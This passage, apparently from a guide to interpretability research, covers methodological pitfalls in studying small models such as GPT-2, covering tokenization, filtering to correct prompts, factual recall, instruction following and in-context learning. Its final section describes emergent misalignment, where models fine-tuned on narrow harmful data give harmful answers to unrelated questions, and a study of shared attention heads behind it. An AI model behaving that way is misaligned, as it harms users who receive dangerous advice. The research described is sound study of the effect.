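Splitting is the easiest problem to check for. If a tokenizer turns both "Marianne" and "Marigold" into " Mari" plus an ending, their first tokens are the same, so the logit difference between those tokens is zero regardless of what the model has computed. Mueller and colleagues avoided this by checking that every name was a single token in all of their models. They couldn't do the same for arithmetic, because Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 split numbers into digits, so they let those models generate as many tokens as the right answer had digits and required an exact match. Names of different lengths also shift the positions of all the tokens after them, which makes averaging and patching by position harder.

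*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that an awkward format can hide what a small model is able to do. One remedy is to compare only the allowed answers. Mueller and colleagues gave GPT-2 small questions such as what colour a box is, after stating that it was brown, with four lettered options. The model's top answer was right 6% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was often not producing a plausible letter at all. When they compared only the four letters, it got 30%, which is no better than guessing because the standard error with 50 questions is about 6 points. The format explained why the first score was below chance, but restricting the answers didn't uncover an ability to answer lettered questions. To test whether the model can retrieve the colour, a researcher could drop the letters and end the prompt with "The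 color of the box is".

If neither tokenization nor the wording of the prompt is likely to explain a failure, the most likely explanation is that the model lacks the ability. GPT-2 scored 0% on addition even though its tokenizer doesn't split the numeric answers and Mueller and colleagues tried six phrasings, including a bare sum followed by an equals sign. Researchers can then choose another task, use a stronger model or train the model to do the task, though training changes the model under study.

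### An audit of GPT-2 small's failures

Even when a model does well overall, its failures may not be random. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined where GPT-2 small goes wrong on indirect object identification. They generated 300 prompts from four templates, 29 names, eight objects and eight places, and counted a prompt as a success only if the first word the model produced was the right name. The model succeeded on 239 prompts, or 79.7%. This doesn't conflict with the 99.3% from Wang and colleagues, whose less strict measure only checks whether the model prefers the right name to the other one.

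Moghadasi and Ghaderi then ran the residual stream entering layer 8 through a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features and looked for features whose activity differed between failures and successes. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 146. The strongest averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys.

The reason was one of the eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", or 93.3%, but on only 19 of the other 255, or 7.5%. It was tempting to conclude that the cryptography feature was interfering with the choice of name, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three controls:

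- They removed the feature's contribution on the 45 "keys" prompts. Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, when it should have risen if the feature was causing the failures.
- They trained a classifier to predict failure from the residual stream without the autoencoder. It scored 0.929 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared to 0.927 for the 100 strongest features.
- They regenerated the prompts with five random seeds. The failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the cryptography feature was the strongest in only one of the five runs.

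The evidence for the effect of the word "keys" is therefore strong, but the explanation based on one feature remains uncertain because the ablation doesn't rule out a mechanism in an earlier layer or one spread over several features.

A simpler explanation may be that "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". The scoring rule would count "the" as a failure even if the model still ranked Mary well above John. Comparing the two names' logits on the 45 prompts would show whether the model failed to favor the correct name or just predicted a different kind of sentence.

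### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

Researchers often discard the prompts that a model gets wrong and analyse the rest. This makes sense because a prompt on which the model fails may not trigger the mechanism they want to explain. For example, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, patched between pairs of prompts and averaged the effects over predictions that were correct under both. Studies of factual recall commonly keep only the facts that the model recalls correctly.

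Studying only the prompts the model gets right limits the result to those prompts. In the audit, "keys" prompts made up 15% of the full set, but they would be only 3 of the 239 successes. A study of those successes could find a tidy circuit and miss that the common word "keys" usually stops the model from giving the right name.

Filtering can also distort how important a component appears. The negative name movers lower the correct name's logit, and the prompts where they lower it most are among those the model is most likely to get wrong. Discarding those prompts could make these heads look weaker than they are.

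The problem is worse when the score is close to chance. In the borderline example, the model got 124 of 200 prompts right. If it solved 48 and guessed on the other 152, about 76 of its right answers were lucky. The model would then score perfectly on the filtered set even though it guessed on about 61% of those prompts. Researchers can remove many of the lucky answers by testing each item in several phrasings and keeping only the items the model always gets right, though this also favours easy items.

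A model can also use different mechanisms for prompts that it answers correctly. When *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks that a model handles in different ways, existing methods returned a single circuit that blended the two. The paper instead groups prompts by how the model appears to process them, then looks for a circuit in each group.

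A study that keeps only the prompts the model gets right should report the model's score before filtering, how many prompts it kept, and which kinds it removed. It should also run the main experiment on the full set. The logit difference makes this possible because it can be computed even when the model answers incorrectly. If the two results differ, the claim should cover only the kinds of prompt that the model gets right.

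## Studying factual recall in a model that knows few facts

GPT-2 small is good at picking names partly because the answer is in the prompt. In factual recall, the answer has to come from the model's weights, and GPT-2 is bad at this. In 2019, OpenAI tested it on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Each prompt began with a few sample questions and answers to show the format, and an answer counted only if it exactly matched an accepted one. GPT-2 XL got 4.1% right. GPT-2 small did no better than the 1.0% scored by a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where".

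The test is hard, and one of GPT-2's creators got only 14 of 100 questions right under the same conditions. Still, some of GPT-2 XL's most confident answers were badly wrong. It named California as the largest US state by area, and Montana as the state that borders Montana to the west. It had learned some facts, though, and was right 63.1% of the time on the 1% of questions where it was most confident.

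GPT-2 small is unreliable at recalling facts even when it is given a sentence to complete, which suits a base model better than a question. Balogh (2026) reports in *Darkness Visible* that the model ranked " Paris" fifth for the capital of France and " Moscow" seventh for the capital of Russia. A test that checks only the top answer would count both facts as unknown, although the model ranked the right city above some 50,000 other tokens each time.

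### How much a small model can store

GPT-2 small may know few facts because it has no room for more. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the capacity of similar models by training them from scratch on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. For example, a birth city drawn from 200 options carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Each person's details total 47.6 bits, excluding the name.

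When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. For GPT-2 small, 2 bits per parameter gives

124 million × 2 = 248 million bits

This is 31 megabytes, or the details of about 5 million people. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-2 small 446 million bits, or 56 megabytes. They trained models on ever larger sets of random token sequences until the amount memorised stopped growing. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so this figure covers everything a model can memorise, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts in English sentences.

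Either estimate leaves room for millions of facts, so lack of space alone doesn't explain a score of 1% or less. The training text matters too. When each fact appeared only 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was also junk, storage of the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. At that rate GPT-2 small would store

124 million ÷ 20 = 6.2 million bits

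or about 130,000 people. The junk did much less damage to facts that appeared 1,000 times. GPT-2's training text came from the web, where a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely, so one would expect the model to have kept mainly the common ones.

Newer work suggests that the per-parameter figures aren't fixed limits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that such estimates are too pessimistic because they come from models that were trained too little. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that could recall every one. The required width grew with the logarithm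 of the number of facts, so each doubling of the facts added a fixed amount to the width.

That count leaves out the token table, which grew with the number of people and things in the facts. The training was also very different from GPT-2's, because each example was only a subject and a relation with one right answer. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute GPT-2's poor recall to its size alone.

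### Why small models lose rare items

Size also affects what a model retains while it trains on a mixture of common and rare material. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this first in a simplified mathematical model that learns many tasks at once. If the model has room for N features, the best choice is to keep the N with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × error that the feature removes on that task

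A feature that removes 0.5 units of error on a task making up 0.1% of the data has a utility of 0.0005. A feature that removes 0.01 units on a task making up 10% of the data has a utility of 0.001, so it gets the model's limited space instead. More training data doesn't help the rare task, because it doesn't change this ranking.

During training, a small model repeatedly forgets what it learns from rare examples. It improves slightly when it sees one, but a long run of common examples then changes the same weights and erases the improvement before the next rare example arrives. A larger model has enough capacity to learn the common tasks well. Those tasks then produce only small updates, so the model retains what it learned from the rare example and can build on it.

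Huang and colleagues added two artificial tasks to the ordinary training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. At the lowest frequency, an example appeared about once in every ten training batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. To isolate the effect of forgetting, the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but bunched them together, for example 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each. The models did worse when the gaps were longer.

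The artificial tasks, comparison and a form of addition, have rules that a model can learn, whereas a fact such as a person's birthplace does not. The model probably forgets isolated facts too, since it also sees them rarely, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

The best-known studies of recall used GPT-2 XL, which has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

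1. In the clean run, the researcher saves all the internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back one saved value, at one token and one layer.

If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

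total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

A large indirect effect means the restored value carries much of the information needed to name the city. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where that information is.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single value at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. The researchers expected restoration to work at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but an effect this early was new. This early effect came mostly from the MLPs. Restoring their outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

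Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. As a further test, they changed the weights of one such MLP so that the model would give a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard set of edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. So changing one MLP is enough to change the answer, but the edit could be overriding an original fact that is still stored somewhere else.

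Causal tracing locates information but doesn't show how it reaches the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. To study this, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, stopped the last token from attending to the subject's tokens in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL, then repeated the test on other sets of nine layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the right answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers.

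They describe recall in three steps, here for the prompt "Beats Music is owned by":

1. Early MLPs add many associations to the vector at the last token of "Beats Music", whatever the prompt is asking about.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the right association, "Apple", and copy it to the last token.

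The evidence for the first step came from applying the logit lens to the subject's vector. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark", "armor" and "comics". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. The third step accounted for about 70% of the predictions, so the explanation didn't fit the other 30%.

Both studies found that the end of the subject's name is important for recall and that MLPs do much of the processing there. Meng and colleagues thought that attention then only copied the retrieved fact to the end of the prompt, but Geva and colleagues found that attention heads often store links between subjects and answers in their own weights.

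### What the known-fact filter does to the sample

Geva and colleagues studied only factual prompts that the model completed correctly. Following a procedure from Meng and colleagues, they collected 1,209 such prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. These counts leave out the prompts each model failed, so the similar sample sizes don't show that the two models know about the same number of facts.

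Keeping only the facts a model recalls correctly fairly predictably biases the sample toward well-known subjects, because models learn best what appears most often in their training data. A finding about how GPT-2 XL recalls the location of the Space Needle may not apply to an obscure water tower, and discarding the failures removes the examples that could show whether it does.

The filter also favors short answers if researchers require the complete answer, because the model has fewer tokens to get right. Geva and colleagues checked only the next token, so "Wash" could count as correct for "Washington". This admits longer answers, but the results then explain only how the model begins its answer, and it might have gone on to write something else.

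Some relations are also easy to guess. Given a prompt about the native language of Pietro Mennea, an Italian sprinter, a model can predict "Italian" from the look of the name without having stored anything about Mennea. Such a guess passes the filter, and researchers then count it as recall. They can catch such guesses by replacing the subject with an invented name of the same kind, such as "Paolo Mennetti". If the model still predicts "Italian" with about the same probability, the prompt doesn't test a stored fact.

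A study of recall should therefore break down the facts that passed its filter by relation, and preferably also by how often the subject appears in a large body of text. If 80% of those facts concern languages and countries, readers need to know that before applying the result to dates or employers.

### Facts that a model stores but doesn't produce

The filter counts a fact as unknown whenever the model fails to give it, but a model can have a fact in its weights and still give a different answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such cases by asking 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When a model got the first token of an answer wrong, they checked whether they could still read the right token from the model's middle layers.

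The check needs a control, because a model prompted for a birthplace may represent many cities without favouring the right one. Ruscio and Thompson therefore compared the right answer with up to eight decoys, answers to other questions about the same relation. They called a failure readable if the right answer scored higher than every decoy. They read the middle layers in three ways and also trained a control probe on randomly chosen answers.

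| Method | Readable failures, range across eight models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Logit lens with a correction for each layer | 33.3–42.5% |
| Probe trained to pick the right answer | 27.2–30.8% |
| All three methods agree | 9.8–16.0% |
| Control probe trained on random answers | 10.0–14.9% |

Random guessing among nine candidates would succeed 11% of the time, about as often as the control probe did. The trained probe succeeded two to three times as often, so the model encodes information about the right answer in some of the cases it fails. But the three methods often disagreed about which cases those were, so the overall rate is more reliable than the result for any single fact.

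Rewording the question gives more direct evidence. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that didn't. Because the model answered correctly in one format, it must have stored these facts or been able to guess them. Copying the residual stream from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network, recovered the right first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases. Copying it from a successful prompt about a different question did so in at most 12.0%.

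In another experiment, they raised the model's internal support for the right answer to the level typical of its correct answers. This recovered the first token in 83.0% to 92.2% of all failures, but only 30.5% to 38.0% of the complete answers came out right. The researchers supplied the right answer in order to make the edit, so it could also work on a fact that the model had never learned. The high first-token recovery therefore doesn't show that the models had stored nearly all of these facts.

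The study also shows how easily a decoding error can distort results. In an earlier version, the code applied the model's final rescaling step twice. As a result, the top decoded token for Qwen2.5-3B matched the model's own top token on only 16% of the prompts checked. Ruscio and Thompson fixed the error and withdrew their claim that models fall into two types. Anyone decoding internal values should first check that their code reproduces the model's output when applied to the last layer.

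They didn't test GPT-2, so their results don't show what share of GPT-2 small's failures involve stored facts. A researcher can begin to sort these failures by trying several phrasings of each fact and comparing the right answer with decoys, both in the output and in the middle layers. The prompt where GPT-2 small ranks " Paris" fifth would be a good candidate. If the four tokens above it are words like "the" and " Paris" ranks above every other capital, the model has probably stored the fact. If none of these tests finds a trace of a fact, the researcher can report finding no sign of it, but this doesn't show that the fact is absent.

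### Recall in Llama and Qwen

The main account of recall came from GPT models, so it might describe only them. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models. They focused on four with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. For each model, they used 100 facts that the model completed correctly.

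In GPT-2 XL and Llama, causal tracing reproduced the known result that restoring early MLPs at the last subject token has large effects. In the two Qwen-based models, restoring early attention had the larger effect, much of it in one layer.

A follow-up test did not match the earlier result for the Qwen-based models. Choe and colleagues restored the value at the last subject token but held one component at its corrupted value, to see how much of the recovery depended on that component. In GPT-2 XL and Llama, holding the early MLPs at their corrupted values removed much of the effect, as expected. In the Qwen-based models, doing the same to early attention made little difference, even though restoring early attention had helped a lot. They think this test failed to suppress attention properly. When they instead set attention outputs to zero over five layers at a time, the results again pointed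 to attention.

They may be right, but one of the three tests still contradicts the finding, and they argued for discounting it only after seeing the result. The two Qwen-based models also don't count as independent confirmation, because one is derived from the other. The paper attributes the difference to the models' designs, but Qwen and GPT-2 were also trained on different text with different tokenizers. For now, the finding is a good reason to check where recall happens in each new model instead of assuming it happens in the early MLPs.

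### Supposed knowledge neurons in GPT-2 small

Some researchers have tried to narrow the search from layers to individual neurons. A 2022 study of the older language model BERT identified "knowledge neurons" by estimating how strongly each neuron influenced the right answer to a factual prompt. Balogh applied the same method to the last MLP of GPT-2 small and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts.

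Eight neurons each appeared in the lists for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. If these neurons stored facts, they should have differed between prompts about Paris and Jupiter. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons belonged to a set of 27 that Balogh had already linked to the general function of adjusting the prediction according to how predictable the text is. Random selection would give an average of 0.18, but this baseline is too low because the method selects influential neurons and these 27 tend to be influential.

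Ablation gave clearer evidence. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, with increases on 17 of the 20 prompts. If the neurons stored the answer, its probability should have fallen. Many of them push the prediction toward common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them made the factual answer more likely. Balogh concludes that the neurons route signals that attention has already supplied. The method finds neurons that affect the answer, but a neuron can do that without storing anything about it.

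Balogh also suggests that editing MLP weights, as Meng and colleagues did, changes this routing rather than the stored facts. The evidence is too narrow to show this, because it comes from the last layer of GPT-2 small, while Meng and colleagues edited a middle layer of GPT-2 XL. Both tracing studies also found that the MLPs contribute most to recall well before the last layer, and Balogh accepts that middle layers may promote right answers. The safer conclusion is that the last MLP of GPT-2 small is a poor place to look for facts, and that a high influence score needs an ablation to confirm it.

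### Three ways to work around weak recall

The simplest remedy is to use a larger or newer model, but recall improves slowly with size. In Ruscio and Thompson's tests, Llama 3.2 1B answered 14.2% of the questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 28.0%, so eight times the parameters only doubled the score. Even the larger model got most of the questions wrong, so a study using it still needs to filter its questions.

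The larger model needs more memory and computing time. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while GPT-2 small takes up half a gigabyte at four. The researcher can also no longer check results against years of published work on GPT-2. If Choe and colleagues are right about Qwen, recall may work differently in the new model.

Another approach is to teach a small model invented facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li did. The researcher then knows every fact in the training data and how often it appeared, and the model can't guess an answer from a famous name. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates suggest that even a model with fewer than a million parameters could store the biographies of 10,000 invented people.

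Training takes most of the computation. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's larger runs, with 10 million people and 1,000 appearances of each fact, took 8.5 days on 64 A100 graphics processors, or about 13,000 processor-hours. If training time is proportional to the number of people, 10,000 people would take about 13 hours on one processor. Each fact also needs to appear in varied wording. They report that a model trained on only one fixed biography per person can memorise the text word for word and still be almost unable to answer questions about it.

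The result will also be about an artificial model. Huang and colleagues blame the loss of rare items on competition between facts and everything else on the web, which is absent when a network is trained only on biographies. Fine-tuning the existing GPT-2 small on invented facts would keep its general language ability, but facts added at the end of training may not be stored in the same places as facts learned throughout it. Mixing the invented facts into ordinary training text from the start avoids both problems, but the researcher has to pay for a full training run.

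The easiest option is to keep GPT-2 and limit the claim to frequent facts. This works well for testing, for example, whether a patching method can locate a fact that the model clearly recalls, because a few hundred reliable examples may be enough. It doesn't work for explaining why models make up answers about obscure people, because limiting the claim to frequent facts excludes those cases. The claim should name the population it covers, such as "facts about well-known places that GPT-2 XL completes correctly", rather than "how language models store knowledge".

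## Studying behaviour in a model that does not follow instructions

GPT-2 does not follow instructions, which limits the behaviours researchers can study in it, just as its weak recall limits the facts they can study. Given the prompt "Translate into French: The cat is asleep.", a base model may add another exercise, such as "Translate into German: The dog is hungry.", instead of translating the sentence.

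GPT-2 does not follow instructions, but a different prompt sometimes produces the behaviour a researcher wants to study. However, some behaviours exist mainly because developers train models to act as assistants, and no rewording will produce those in GPT-2.

### Behaviours that GPT-2 lacks

GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests. If someone asks it how to pick a lock, it may describe some tools or add a second question. Researchers have studied refusal of harmful requests in models as small as Qwen1.5 0.5B, which is roughly four times the size of GPT-2 small. Even the base version of that model refuses some requests, possibly because its training text included chatbot output. GPT-2 is older than those chatbots, so its training text could not have included their output, which makes it a base model in a stricter sense than many newer ones.

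Assistants also decline to answer questions when they lack the information to answer them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined this in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which each answered 30% to 32% of the test questions correctly. On questions about events after its training data ended, Llama declined to answer in 475 of its 487 failures. Qwen declined in only about a third of its failures. Models with similar knowledge can therefore behave very differently, and the smallest one available may not be typical.

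GPT-2 also has no default assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied this persona in three models, the smallest of which, Gemma 2 27B, is more than 200 times the size of GPT-2 small. It compared each model's activations in its default persona with those when it played other roles. The assistant was near one extreme of the main direction along which the roles differed. Smaller assistant models also have default personas, but may represent them differently.

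Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Qwen3.5-0.8B can do this with fewer than one billion parameters. According to Qwen, reasoning raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and problem solving, from 29.7% to 42.3%. But it lowered the score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions, from 52.1% to 44.0%. In the 2-billion-parameter version, reasoning raised the IFEval score from 61.2% to 78.6%. A study of how reasoning helps a model follow instructions would therefore need at least the larger of these two models.

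Researchers also want to know whether models can report on their own internal states. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) added a steering vector to a model's internal values for one sentence in a list and asked the model to identify that sentence. With five sentences, guessing would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3B reached about 65% and Llama 8B about 88%, but Llama 1B did no better than chance. The smallest model to succeed was a Gemma 4 model with about 2 billion parameters.

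These scores are from the best layer and vector strength for each model. In a version with ten sentences, where guessing scores 10%, Llama 3B averaged only 14.4% across all settings and Llama 8B 16.8%. Success also doesn't require much self-knowledge, since a model might attend to whichever sentence has unusual internal values and copy its number.

A yes-or-no question would have been worse. When Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it detected an injected thought, the steering vector made "Yes" more likely. It raised the probability by almost exactly the same amount when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found smaller shifts on control questions than on the question about injected thoughts in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which it calls a small model. But the probability of "Yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

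### Recasting the task as text completion

Many ordinary tasks don't need an instruction. Suppose a researcher wants to know how GPT-2 judges film reviews and starts with this prompt:

"Is this review positive or negative? The plot was dull and the acting was worse."

GPT-2 may respond with another review. A version that suits a base model is:

"The plot was dull and the acting was worse. Overall, the film was"

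The next word now expresses the judgement, so the researcher can compare the logits of " bad" and " good" over a few hundred reviews and run the usual capability check.

The new prompt needs its own baseline, because " good" may be more common than " bad" after "the film was", whatever came before. Suppose the logit of " bad" minus the logit of " good" is −1.5 after a neutral sentence such as "The film lasted two hours" and −0.3 after the negative review. " good" has the higher logit both times, so a simple accuracy score would count the review as an error. But the review has raised the difference by 1.2, which makes " bad" about 3.3 times as likely relative to " good" as it was after the neutral sentence. The model has picked up the tone of the review, which can be seen only by comparing the two results.

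Recasting also makes the task easier in ways that affect the mechanism. To answer the original question, a model has to recognise that it is a question, find the two options and apply them to the review. None of that is necessary in the recast version, so a circuit found there won't include the parts that do it. A researcher comparing GPT-2 with an instruction-tuned model should give both the recast prompt. Otherwise, a difference between their circuits could come from the prompts.

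The model may also be using a cruder method than the researcher assumes. Words like "dull" tend to appear near other negative words, so GPT-2 could get most reviews right without identifying the reviewer's opinion. Reviews such as "The plot was anything but dull" can test for this. If the model fails on those, the researcher can still claim that GPT-2 continues negative wording with negative words, but not that it identifies the reviewer's opinion.

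Recasting doesn't work for behaviours that depend on the model's role as an assistant. For example, if a librarian in a story is asked for lock-picking instructions, GPT-2 might well make the librarian refuse. But it would be predicting what a character does, and it could as easily write a librarian who helps. The circuit for that prediction may have little in common with the one that makes an assistant refuse its own user.

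### Putting examples in the prompt

A base model can also work out a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model should continue with " late", even though nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt without any change to its weights.

The examples in the prompt can also skew the results. If three out of four example reviews have the label "positive", the model can score well on positive reviews by repeating the most common label, so the labels should be balanced. A useful control is to shuffle the example answers among the questions. If accuracy stays the same, the model isn't learning the task from how the questions and answers are paired.

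Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, in large models as well as small ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, put that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

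They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including all four sizes of GPT-2, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Induction heads and function vector heads overlap in behaviour, so each ablation of one type spared the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads did far more. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, the two types mattered about equally, and the gap grew with model size.

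Someone who studied only Pythia 70M would conclude that induction heads account for much of the performance on the task, which is largely wrong for the bigger models. Induction heads and the mechanism that the bigger models mainly use can produce the same answers, so checking that a small model can do the task won't show which one it uses.

The order in which models learn these mechanisms suggests why size might matter. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started as strong induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models learn simple copying first and later replace it with a more effective mechanism, and that Pythia 70M may be too small to learn the later one. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because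 Llama 2 7B also had weak function vector heads by their measure.

The disagreement with the earlier work comes partly from how each study measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. For that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, whereas function vector heads mattered more for accuracy on tasks. A study of in-context learning in GPT-2 should therefore state which measure it uses.

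The format of the examples can matter as much as the task. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B five examples of one task, such as repeating a word, and patched in internal values from examples of another, such as writing a word in capitals. Patching the last token of the final example never switched the task in any of the 28 layers, even though a probe could identify the task from that token with 100% accuracy. Patching all the example answers at once in layer 8 made the model write capitals in 47 of 50 cases.

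That was one of the most favourable pairs of tasks, and the average over all 56 pairs was only 16.7%. Transfer fell to zero when the two sets of examples showed the same task but one added a full stop to each answer, or when one gave a word's length as "5" and the other as "five". Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template for the output, spread across the examples, rather than an abstract description of the task. One of their controls makes the role of position less clear, because the model still wrote capitals in 11 of 20 cases when they patched the values into shuffled positions.

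Cheng and Zhang's result seems to conflict with that of Yin and Steinhardt, who could restore a task in most models by adding a single vector a third of the way through the network. The difference may be due to the prompts. Yin and Steinhardt used prompts with shuffled answers, which didn't demonstrate any consistent task, whereas Cheng and Zhang had to override five correct examples of a different task.

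Cheng and Zhang repeated the main experiment on three other models, but the smallest had a billion parameters, so GPT-2 small may behave differently. Until someone tests it, it is safest to keep punctuation, separators and answer length identical in any two prompts used for patching, and then repeat the experiment in a second format.

### Using a small model that follows instructions

If a behaviour depends on following instructions, the simplest solution is often to replace GPT-2 with a newer model of similar size. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* describes an instruction-following model with 170 million parameters in its embedding table and 100 million in the layers that process the text. GPT-2 small has about 85 million parameters in its layers, so its failure to follow instructions has more to do with its age and training than with its size.

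IFEval scores show that small models have become better at following instructions. eWeek's *Gemma 3 270M* reports a score for Google's model, and Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* compares the scores of several others, including two of the company's own.

| Model | Parameters | IFEval score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 230 million | 71.7% | Liquid AI |
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | 51.2% | eWeek |
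| Granite 4.0-350M | 350 million | 53.5% | Liquid AI |
| LFM2.5-350M | 350 million | 77.0% | Liquid AI |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without reasoning | 0.8 billion | 59.9% | Liquid AI |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without reasoning | 0.8 billion | 52.1% | Qwen |

The two scores for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the successor to Qwen3-0.6B, differ by almost 8 points, so small gaps between models tested by different companies are weak evidence of a real difference. The two scores are further apart with reasoning switched on, when Qwen reports 44.0% and Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* reports 32.9%. Still, the smallest model in the table has one of the highest scores, so parameter count is a poor guide to which model will follow instructions.

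IFEval tests only instructions that are easy to check, such as a minimum length, and a bad answer can still satisfy them. In *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, Willison found that Google's model could answer very basic questions, such as the capital of France. But when he asked it about a dozen times to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle, the best result was a blank square, and one response was a poem. Researchers should test the particular request they plan to study, because a model that scores 51% on IFEval may still fail at it.

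As in studies of recall, a researcher who switches from GPT-2 to another model can no longer use most of the results published on GPT-2. But they can often run the same prompt through the new model's base and instruction-tuned versions to see what the extra training changed.

### Training the behaviour in

When no convenient model has the behaviour they want to study, researchers can train one to show it, which they call a model organism. They also train models to follow a known rule, but they do that to grade interpretability methods. Hahami and colleagues made a model organism from Llama 1B, which at first couldn't tell which of ten sentences they had altered. Training it on examples of the task raised its average score from 9.6% to 60.6%.

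The model's score reached only 28.2% when the training examples always altered the same layer, and 14.9% when they used random noise instead of vectors for real concepts. The training also raised the score on a related task, judging which of two sentences had the stronger alteration, from 30.2% to as much as 52.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so the training only brought the model's average up to about chance.

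Emergent misalignment is the best-known example related to safety. Researchers train a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, and it starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The first experiments used insecure code. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as occurring across model families, sizes and training methods. The effect appears even when researchers leave the original model fixed and train only a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of extra weights.

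Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for a shared mechanism in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on one of Turner and colleagues' datasets. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far the head pushed the model's internal values in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of such heads would be

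368 × (5/368)³ ≈ 0.001
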